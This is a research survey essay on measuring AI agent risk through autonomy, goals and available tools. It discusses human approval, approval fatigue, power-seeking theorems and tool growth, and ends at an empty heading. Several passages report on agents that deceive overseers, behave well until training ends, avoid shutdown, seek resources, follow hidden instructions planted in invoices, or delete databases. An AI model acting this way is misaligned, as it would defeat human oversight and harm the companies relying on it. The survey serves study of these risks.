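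Three researchers scored ten applications. They gave eight the highest grade for actions, meaning the agent can run arbitrary code, and seven the highest grade for acting without consulting a person. Cihon and colleagues measured the scorers' agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. The way kappa is calculated may also partly explain the low figure, since disagreements lower it sharply when most applications get the same grade.

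Inspecting an agent's code can show whether it has to ask for approval, but not how carefully people review its requests. It can also make a system look supervised when a person talks to one agent while several others work unsupervised behind it. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that asks for approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks before every mouse click.

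They also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, so the framework's designers influence how much autonomy other people's agents have. But one of the ten applications, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protective container that AutoGen uses by default.

Feng and colleagues propose running the agent instead. An evaluator first gives it a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the evaluator tries again with approvals, then with advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The least involvement the agent needs to succeed determines its level.

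This method could give a misleading result for an agent that does its job badly. An invoice agent that confidently pays the wrong suppliers would need a lot of help to pass the test, so it would get a low autonomy level even if the company let it work unsupervised. The test measures how much help an agent needs to do well, which may differ from how much supervision it gets.

Feng and colleagues also suggest "autonomy certificates". An outside body, such as a government agency, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. New tools can change when an agent needs approval, so the certificate would have to reflect the agent's action space, and the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool.

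### Tying liability to autonomy

The policy institute Interface has proposed using autonomy levels to help decide who pays when an agent causes harm. Its paper *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) takes British law on self-driving cars as its model. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Interface explains, the person in the driver's seat isn't responsible for driving offences that occur while the car is driving itself. The authorised company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible instead. Under an earlier act, the insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

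Interface uses its own five levels, based on the user's control, the range of tasks and the agent's access to outside tools. It expects liability to fall mainly on users at levels 1 to 3 and to shift towards developers at levels 4 and 5, where users have less control. Developers would then have a reason to build in approval steps for financial transactions, because a more controllable agent would expose them to less legal risk.

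Interface acknowledges that the comparison with cars has limits. A self-driving car needs official authorisation before it can use British roads, but agents have no comparable approval system. Users of the most autonomous agents might also deploy them carelessly if they escaped liability, so Interface wants both sides to bear some liability.

Another difficulty is that the user can often change an agent's autonomy level. The company with the invoice agent could turn off payment approvals, and a rule based only on levels would then shift liability to a developer who had no part in the decision. A court would need to know who chose the setting as well as what it was.

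### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use agents in their work. It draws on sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on 998,481 tool calls (requests to run a tool) by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started working to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks may have contributed. Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, though, because a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in less time.

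Users also approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This makes sense for programmers, who can test the code and often undo a mistake. It would be a poor way to supervise bank transfers, which may be impossible to reverse by the time anyone notices a problem.

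Anthropic asked Claude to score each tool call by the customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Low autonomy meant following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy meant operating independently. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. The table shows some of the groups at the extremes.

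| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

An agent with little autonomy can clearly do more damage than one with a lot. A laboratory agent following close instructions could do serious damage, while unsupervised system checks are fairly harmless. But the risk scores mostly describe how bad an error would be, not how likely it is, so they can't be used to refute the claim that autonomy makes harm more likely. Some of the actions may also not have been real. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades went through, and it suspects that many of the attempts to steal data were security tests.

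A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, though this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for harder work, at 67% of calls on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest, and complex work is often the hardest to check afterwards. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

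The figures cover one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. An agent that edits a file 100 times counts 100 times as much as one that makes a single large payment.

Developers in a wider range of industries reported limiting how long their agents work without a person stepping in. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on 86 systems that were in production or in pilot use. Of the 60 systems for which they had an answer, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five.

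Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and 16 of them used workflows with a largely predetermined sequence of tasks. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment. The teams generally limited autonomy to make their systems more reliable. They sometimes limited tools for the same reason, for example by letting an agent read a live system but not change it.

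The survey dates from 2025, and Pan and colleagues recruited many of the participants at events for agent developers and through their own professional networks. They caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The number of steps is also a crude guide to danger, because an agent can do more harm by emptying a bank account in one step than by reading ten invoices in ten. Neither this survey nor Anthropic's study compares how much harm agents do with and without supervision, which would require an experiment.

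### When approval becomes routine

A person can be involved in every decision and still prevent very little harm. In the Anthropic test described in the first section, professional testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown, and they did worse as the session went on. Feng and colleagues call this "rubber stamping" and list it as an open problem for agents at level 4. They add that a misaligned agent could exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

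Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". It has plenty of time to develop, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Some users avoid it by running the agent in an isolated environment, but others turn off every permission request, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Requiring approval for every action can therefore lead users to remove the approval step entirely.

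People can keep control of an agent while approving fewer of its actions. Anthropic says its automated check matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. According to the blog Hyrax, which relays the company's figures, the check caught 89% of the commands used in the test, and its performance didn't decline during a session.

Suppose an automated check that good replaced the clerk who reviews the invoice agent's payments and changes to bank details. With the invented figures from the first section, the expected harm would fall from $1,600 a month to about $510. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent would become more autonomous, because its user would do less. The calculation shows that autonomy and expected harm can move in opposite directions, although a check that is good at spotting dangerous commands might be much worse at spotting forged invoices.

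People may also pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of the difference may arise because people have preferences about plans, whereas most individual commands are routine and safe.

How dangerous it is to leave an agent unsupervised depends on what it can do. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, for example, could run unsupervised for a year and at worst get a sum wrong, as long as nobody used its answers to make payments.

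An agent's autonomy also depends on where and how people use it. Anthropic describes autonomy as the joint result of the model's behaviour, the user's approach to oversight and the product's design. Two companies could buy the same invoice agent and use the same settings, but a clerk at one might open every attachment while a clerk at the other approves 50 payments in a morning. Nobody could detect that difference by testing the agent before it was sold.

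Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that human review is the last chance to catch errors of every kind. Removing a tool prevents only the harms that require that tool, and someone has to anticipate those harms first. A clerk who reviews payments can stop a bad one without knowing whether it came from a forged invoice, a misplaced decimal point or a misaligned agent. In the formula from the first section, good review reduces the expected harm in every row it covers, including rows nobody listed.

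Mitchell and colleagues support this with a case from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared different warning systems and found it was a false alarm. If the computers had been able to launch a response themselves, people might not have had time to make that comparison.

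But the people in that case had a second source of information. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice has nothing to compare the summary with. Reviewing actions individually also can't catch a harm that no single action reveals, such as the bank run described in the first section.

The protection a company loses by removing human review therefore depends on how good the review was, and a clerk who reviews no better than Anthropic's testers adds little. To improve the review, the company could show the clerk the original invoice and purchase order beside each request, and ask about few enough payments that the clerk has time to read the documents.

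## The view that goals matter most

A clerk who reviews payments, however carefully, only reacts to what the agent proposes. Some researchers look for the danger in the goal behind those proposals.

The word "goal" covers three things in this debate: goal complexity and goal-directedness, both described in the first section, and the content of a goal, meaning the outcome sought.

An invoice agent that retries a rejected payment by every available route is pursuing a simple goal persistently. Another agent might draw up a sophisticated cash plan for the whole year but drop it the first time a supplier complains. A third might try to reduce the number of overdue bills, and a fourth might try to get suppliers their money. The last two agents could be equally persistent and have equally complex goals, and differ only in whether the suppliers get paid.

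The case for worrying about goals uses all three senses. Complexity helps explain how an agent ends up with a goal whose content is wrong, and why nobody notices. Directedness explains why a wrong goal can do more damage than a wrong figure, because an agent that pursues an outcome will work around obstacles.

### From complex goals to instrumental subgoals

The argument starts from the premise that people leave more unsaid when they give an agent a broad goal than a narrow one. A finance director who asks the agent to manage the company's cash for a year probably won't tell it not to take out an expensive loan, hold back the tax payment or bully a small supplier into redating its invoices. A human treasurer would know not to do these things without being told. An instruction to pay a particular invoice by Friday leaves far fewer gaps for the agent to fill.

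The results of a complex goal are also hard to check, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, so the company will probably judge the year's work by some convenient number. If the company also trains the agent on that number, the agent may learn to pursue the number instead of the goal.

The third step concerns instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few of these serve almost any final goal, and called this instrumental convergence. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources, and later writers added power. A larger credit line, access to more accounts, and not being replaced in June would all help the agent managing a year's cash. It could pursue them without valuing money or survival for their own sake. A goal that ends on Friday gives an agent much less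 reason to pursue such things, because resources take time to acquire and their benefits come later.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a highly capable system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well as long as it predicted that supervisors would penalise bad behaviour, as they usually do in training. The system would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over.

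Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of reasoning into a policy proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, including those trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests of sufficiently capable ones are unlikely to reveal it. They mainly propose that governments prohibit developers from building these agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also want mandatory reporting.

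The proposal applies to agents based on how they plan and how capable they are. It could cover a capable long-term planner that has not yet been given any tools, but presumably not an agent that pays one bill at a time, even if that agent has unlimited access to a bank account. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) also warns of existential risks from agents that plan, but argues that regulators should look at the sequences of actions agents carry out autonomously.

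If Cohen and colleagues are right about testing, passing a test is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because a dangerous agent would pass too. It is also hard to see what test result could prove them wrong, so their argument depends largely on whether its third step holds in theory.

### A theorem about power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle mathematically whether capable agents would tend to seek power, or whether the idea merely projects human instincts onto machines. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The rewards represent the agent's goal, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards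 count. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power that a state gives an agent, they take a distribution of possible reward functions, work out the best an agent could do from that state under each one, and average the results. They write this measure in capitals:

**POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]**

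Here V is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't influence. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and makes POWER a weighted average of future reward per step.

Imagine a patient agent at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, A, where the agent stays for good. The right path leads to a hub, where the agent can choose one of three end states, B, C or D. Each end state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each set of four rewards represents one possible goal.

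The hub is the better choice unless A has a higher reward than B, C and D. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the hub is better for three goals in four. A's reward averages 1/2, while the highest reward among B, C and D averages 3/4. These averages are also the POWER of A and of the hub.

If a fourth end state is added beyond the hub, A is best only when its reward is higher than those of all four. The hub is then best for four goals in five, and the expected best reward available through it rises to 4/5, while A's expected reward stays at 1/2.

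| End states beyond the hub | Share of goals for which the hub is best | POWER of the hub | POWER of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 1/2 |

The second and third columns match only because the rewards are uniform. The agent's choice also depends on how much it values later rewards. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare A with the hub itself, and it would go right only half the time if the hub's reward were another random draw.

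The theorems don't require uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues consider every way of arranging a given set of rewards among the states. Suppose one of the four end states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The 1 is on A in one of the four arrangements and beyond the hub in the other three. In general, if one part of an environment contains a relabelled copy of another part, at least as many arrangements favour the larger part as the smaller one. One version of the theorem covers every discount rate but requires a symmetry that few environments have. Another applies to many more environments, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.

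The second version leads to the result about shutdown. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, like A. Under most ways of assigning rewards, some other state is better, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the scoring is arbitrary, it is still best under most scoring systems not to run straight into a ghost, because a live player can reach thousands of other outcomes.

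Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable and even superhuman systems are rarely optimal. In some environments, seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. They also don't know when an agent that seeks POWER would take power away from anyone else, but they conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

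The theorem's result depends largely on the number of options, although people usually read it as a result about goals. The example at the fork doesn't specify what the agent wants. The share of goals favouring the hub rose from 3/4 to 4/5 because the agent had one more place to go, and closing two of the original three exits would cut the share to 1/2 without any change to the goals. The theorem does require the agent to be goal-directed, meaning that it has some goal and pursues it well, since an agent that chose paths at random would have no tendency to go right. But the goal doesn't have to be complex, and the result holds for most kinds of goals.

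### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine instrumental convergence. Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia might have desires drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow then distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to Sia from the claim that it would be rational for Sia to pursue power, which depends on what Sia would have to give up, the chance of failure and the alternatives. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow doesn't pursue it because the money isn't worth the time. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise waste time by acquiring resources first.

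Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, random desires are as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. Biases appear when there are three or more options, or a series of decisions. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three acts, its probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. In many decisions, Sia is also more likely to keep its current desires than to change them, and it tends to make choices that allow more choices later.

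The last bias resembles the result about the hub. Gallow imagines a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one. Sia will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is worth taking only if Sia prefers it to all the later ones.

But an option that leads to more choices isn't always safer. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. All else being equal, Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to many more choices. Depending on how the situation is structured, the same bias can make Sia more likely to avoid shutdown, as at the fork, or to risk death, as here.

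Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence is "mostly false" and that the three biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. An outcome can be improbable even if there is a real bias towards it. For example, someone choosing a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Other philosophers question the concepts behind the convergence arguments. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This challenges Bostrom's claim about goal preservation, which Gallow partly accepts. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, it isn't obvious whether a credit line promotes the goal of paying suppliers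 if the invoice agent never draws on it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, finding truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But it argues that the claim often predicts little, because many of an agent's options can't be ranked by how much power they give. This is probably true for an invoice agent choosing which of two small bills to pay first. The prediction becomes more useful if agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, so the strength of the argument depends on what the agent is able to do.

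### Counting goals and choosing them

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) asks whether the mathematics supports the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, without disputing the mathematics itself. One objection concerns how the theorem counts states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does little of note, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network.

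For example, if five Dreamland states replace A at the fork and the hub still leads to three end states, the highest of the eight rewards is in Dreamland for five out of eight goals. For most goals, the best path is now the one that amounts to shutdown, although nothing of substance has changed.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem have two possible responses, each with a drawback. They can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike. But then the agent's evaluation of the states matters more than their number, which weakens the counting argument. Or they can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers have an easy fix for agents that resist shutdown.

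Another objection is that developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. Most of the things a person could do on meeting an old lady who needs help are worse than helping her, but a person of ordinary decency is still unlikely to mug her. Thorstad thinks the same applies to an agent with even moderate moral understanding and motivation. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad objects that they need a separate argument for this difficulty, because the theorem doesn't establish it.

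Thorstad makes much the same point about an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In their "Bit Universe", an agent gives each region of the universe a weight and uses up resources in low-weight regions to improve those with higher weights. This harms people if they live in a low-weight region. But the weights are inputs to the model, and if the designers set the human region's weight high, the agent would bring resources into that region instead.

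An agent could also value power as one consideration among many without wanting nearly enough of it to disempower anybody. Thorstad, for example, hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter too.

This last point is more reassuring about the end of humanity than about the invoice agent. An agent that hid a failed payment to avoid being replaced would be seeking power on a very small scale, but it could still cost its company a lot of money. It is also unclear how much moral understanding helps, since an agent may know what its company would want and still pursue a different goal.

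### What training leaves open

Real agents learn their goals in training, rather than getting them at random or directly from their designers. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the earlier result beyond optimal agents to "retargetable" ones, roughly those whose behaviour changes if someone changes what they aim for. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, used that extension to examine how training affects the argument.

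An agent's training-compatible goal set contains every goal that would make its behaviour in training optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

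The invoice agent could have the same problem. If every bill in its training was genuine and undisputed, the goals "get suppliers paid" and "lower the number of overdue bills" would lead to the same actions. The actions would differ only when a disputed bill arrived and the agent could mark it as settled without paying anyone.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. The agent never visited the states reachable from there during training, so the training-compatible goals can assign any rewards to them. For any goal that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could reach and return to repeatedly gives a goal that still fits the training but favours carrying on. If there are n such states, at least n goals favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown, so the agent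 avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. This minimum again depends on the number of options, and with three such states it is three quarters, as at the fork.

This partly answers the complaint about designers. Their choices restrict the agent's goals, but only in situations like those in training. The proof assumes that the agent learns one of the compatible goals at random. It also assumes that the agent is patient, that rewards are nonnegative, that the set of states is finite, and that the agent encounters no states from training once it reaches the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions as simplifications that others could relax.

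The random choice is the most doubtful assumption. Training may favour simple goals, or goals close to what the developers described, and the proof doesn't rule that out. A developer could also include shutdowns in training, which would restrict the rewards that compatible goals could assign to being switched off. The proof wouldn't cover that case, though the agent might still meet an unfamiliar kind of shutdown later. Thorstad adds that a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't amount to a tendency to seek power over people.

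The theorems show that a wide range of goals could give an agent reason to keep its options open, but experiments on goal conflict are needed to find out how often real agents have such goals or act on them.

### How long a task an agent can complete

The best-known measurements related to goal complexity come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), describes a suite of 170 tasks that both people and AI agents attempted. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from this human time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

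An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. The agent may finish in minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can run unsupervised.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought the forecast was much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure was wide, however, running from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite had few very long tasks, and the best models could already do nearly everything in it. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

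*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), METR's next major update, reported results on publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

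Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Developers therefore find it harder to train agents for the complex, hard-to-check goals that most worry people who hold this view, such as managing a company's cash well over several years. This difficulty may delay the danger from very capable planners, but it also means that companies may give agents long, vague goals that the agents handle badly.

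Benchmark results may not carry over to ordinary work either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections extrapolate from a separate index of benchmark scores, so the gap is stronger evidence against the projections than against METR's own measurements.

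Human time is a rough proxy for goal complexity. Copying 2,000 invoices into a spreadsheet might take a person a week, but the goal is simple. Deciding which of two suppliers to pay when there is only enough cash for one might take ten minutes but involve a difficult trade-off. The time horizon also varies by a large factor with the kind of task and with the people whose times are used as the baseline. METR (2026) cautions that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs half as many interventions, its failures will probably be more complicated and take more work to fix.

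A time horizon describes which tasks an agent can complete when asked, but not how hard it would try to overcome an obstacle or whether it would pursue the right goal.

### How strongly an agent pursues a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a formal measure of persistence towards an outcome. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

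To calculate MEG, a researcher chooses a candidate goal. The researcher then works out the most random behaviour that would achieve each possible level of success. This gives a set of predictions that assume nothing about the agent except its goal and its level of skill. MEG is the accuracy of the best of these predictions minus the accuracy of guessing at random.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

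A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the mouse's behaviour is just as predictable from the position of the cheese. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. Ten two-way choices allow a score of up to 6.93, so a higher score may reflect only a larger problem. Like POWER, the score seems to describe the agent but depends partly on the agent's options.

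Researchers can also use MEG to help identify an agent's goal by comparing the scores for different candidates. For the invoice agent, the candidates might be getting suppliers paid and lowering the number of overdue bills. The scores would differ only if the test included cases in which the two goals call for different actions, such as disputed bills. Researchers who don't know what the goal might be can use a version of MEG that searches a whole class of candidates.

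So far, MacDermott and colleagues have demonstrated their algorithms only in small experiments. The method requires a model of how the agent's decisions affect the outcome. A researcher can write one for a mouse in a grid, but writing one for an agent with a web browser would be extremely hard.

### Alarming goals without the means

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is always zero for an outcome that the system's decisions can't affect. If the invoice agent had no bank connection and couldn't influence anyone who has one, it would score zero for the goal of emptying the company's account, even if it would empty it as soon as it got a login.

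This result is reasonable for a measure based on behaviour, but it also shows that knowing an agent's goal is not enough to estimate the harm it could do. In the formula from the first section, an agent's inclination to steal adds nothing to the expected harm if none of its available actions could move the money. An agent with an ordinary goal and full access to the account could easily do more damage by misreading a decimal point.

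Those who think goals matter most can answer that the actions available to an agent rarely stay the same for long. The company may add a bank connection next quarter, and the agent's goal will already be in place. An agent that writes to a clerk can also try to persuade the clerk to make the payment. And if the argument about instrumental subgoals is even partly right, an agent with long-term goals may try to get more access, perhaps by truthfully telling the finance director that it could pay suppliers faster with its own bank login.

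## The view that available actions matter most

The invoice agent can't move the company's money without the bank login, whatever its goal. People who think available actions matter most consider this limit the most important fact about agents. Stein makes the fullest case for the view and tries to measure how fast the range of actions available to agents is growing.

### From tendency to harm

The first section mentioned the argument that a model that tends to misbehave causes harm only through its tools. Stein applies this argument to misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural harm.

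Tools affect misuse in two ways. An agent that reads the open web is more likely to come across a hidden instruction, and it can obey that instruction only if it has a tool that does what the attacker wants. Suppose a forged invoice contains an instruction to forward the company's bank statements to a stranger. If the agent has no way to send anything outside the company, it can't leak the statements even if the forgery fools it.

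Stein's discussion of mistakes and misalignment cites agents in commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Those agents had tools for irreversible actions, such as running code and modifying databases. A misaligned agent with only reasoning tools, such as a calculator and a scratchpad, can deceive its user but can't act directly.

If thousands of agents run on one model, a bad update affects them all, and the damage depends on what those agents can do. Ordinary tools could also lead to structural harm, because agents that click through websites or make phone calls could flood government sites or emergency lines designed for people.

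The incidents don't settle the dispute, because many agents with similar tools have deleted nothing. A better, practical reason to start with tools is that a company can read its agent's list of tools before anything goes wrong and remove one in minutes. It can estimate the agent's propensity to cause harm only by watching how the agent behaves.

Published tools can also give early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar tool for agents appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic added calendar tools to Claude the following April, and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT that August.

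### Five ways an action space grows

Stein identifies five attributes of tools that enlarge an action space and amplify risk. The invoice examples are not from the paper.

| Attribute | Smaller action space | Larger action space | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct impact | Perceives or analyses | Acts on something outside the model | From reading the mailbox to sending payments |
| Generality | Works in a constrained environment | Works in an unconstrained one | From a tool that pays registered suppliers to a web browser |
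| Stakes | Supports work where errors matter little | Supports work where errors matter a lot | From filing receipts to moving money |
| Scale of use | Few tasks, one country | Many tasks, worldwide | From one firm to thousands of firms |
| Authorship | People wrote the tool | AI agents helped to write it | From a programmer's payment tool to one that a coding agent wrote |

A general-purpose tool that can act, such as one that controls a computer's mouse, expands the action space most.

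Unlike the other items on this list, scale and authorship don't change what a particular agent can do. A payment tool sends the same payments no matter how many firms use it or who wrote it. Stein includes scale because risks such as bank runs depend on what all agents can do together. Authorship matters because once agents build tools for other agents, human effort no longer limits how many tools exist, and new ones may appear faster than anyone can oversee them.

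### Counting the tools

Stein measured these attributes using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. Developers package tools in small programs called MCP servers, usually one for each service. A server for an email service might offer separate tools for searching, reading and sending.

Stein gathered 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates, documentation and servers that nobody had marked as a favourite, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and each server as narrow or general-purpose. It also matched tools to work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download counts from two public software registries,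 which covered 3,854 of the servers.

| Measure | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools as a share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same, for tools from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools as a share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Share of new servers with signs of AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

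The change is mostly in what developers download. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools, and the general-purpose share of published servers has stayed near 21%. Much of the shift comes from a few popular tools that control a browser or a whole computer. These tools combine two of the attributes in the table, because they are general-purpose and can act. Tools that can act were involved in 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers. By contrast, 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow.

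The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, while the number of tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold, from about 4,888 to 177,436. Developers therefore don't seem to have turned to payments in particular, though setting servers against tools is only a rough comparison. A financial regulator would still care about the absolute number of payment servers. Stein did this part of the work in a trial with the UK's financial authorities and found a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse and less closely regulated.

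Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States, though the registry that supplied this information has mostly Western users.

Stein estimates stakes from an O\*NET survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Most action tools support occupations in the middle of this scale, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the exception, with far more high-stakes action tools than expected from this pattern.

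This method gives a tool the stakes of the job it supports, which may differ from the stakes of what the tool itself does. Stein notes that the medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The method can also understate the stakes. Software occupations mostly count as medium-stakes, yet a coding agent deleted one of the databases.

### How far to trust the figures

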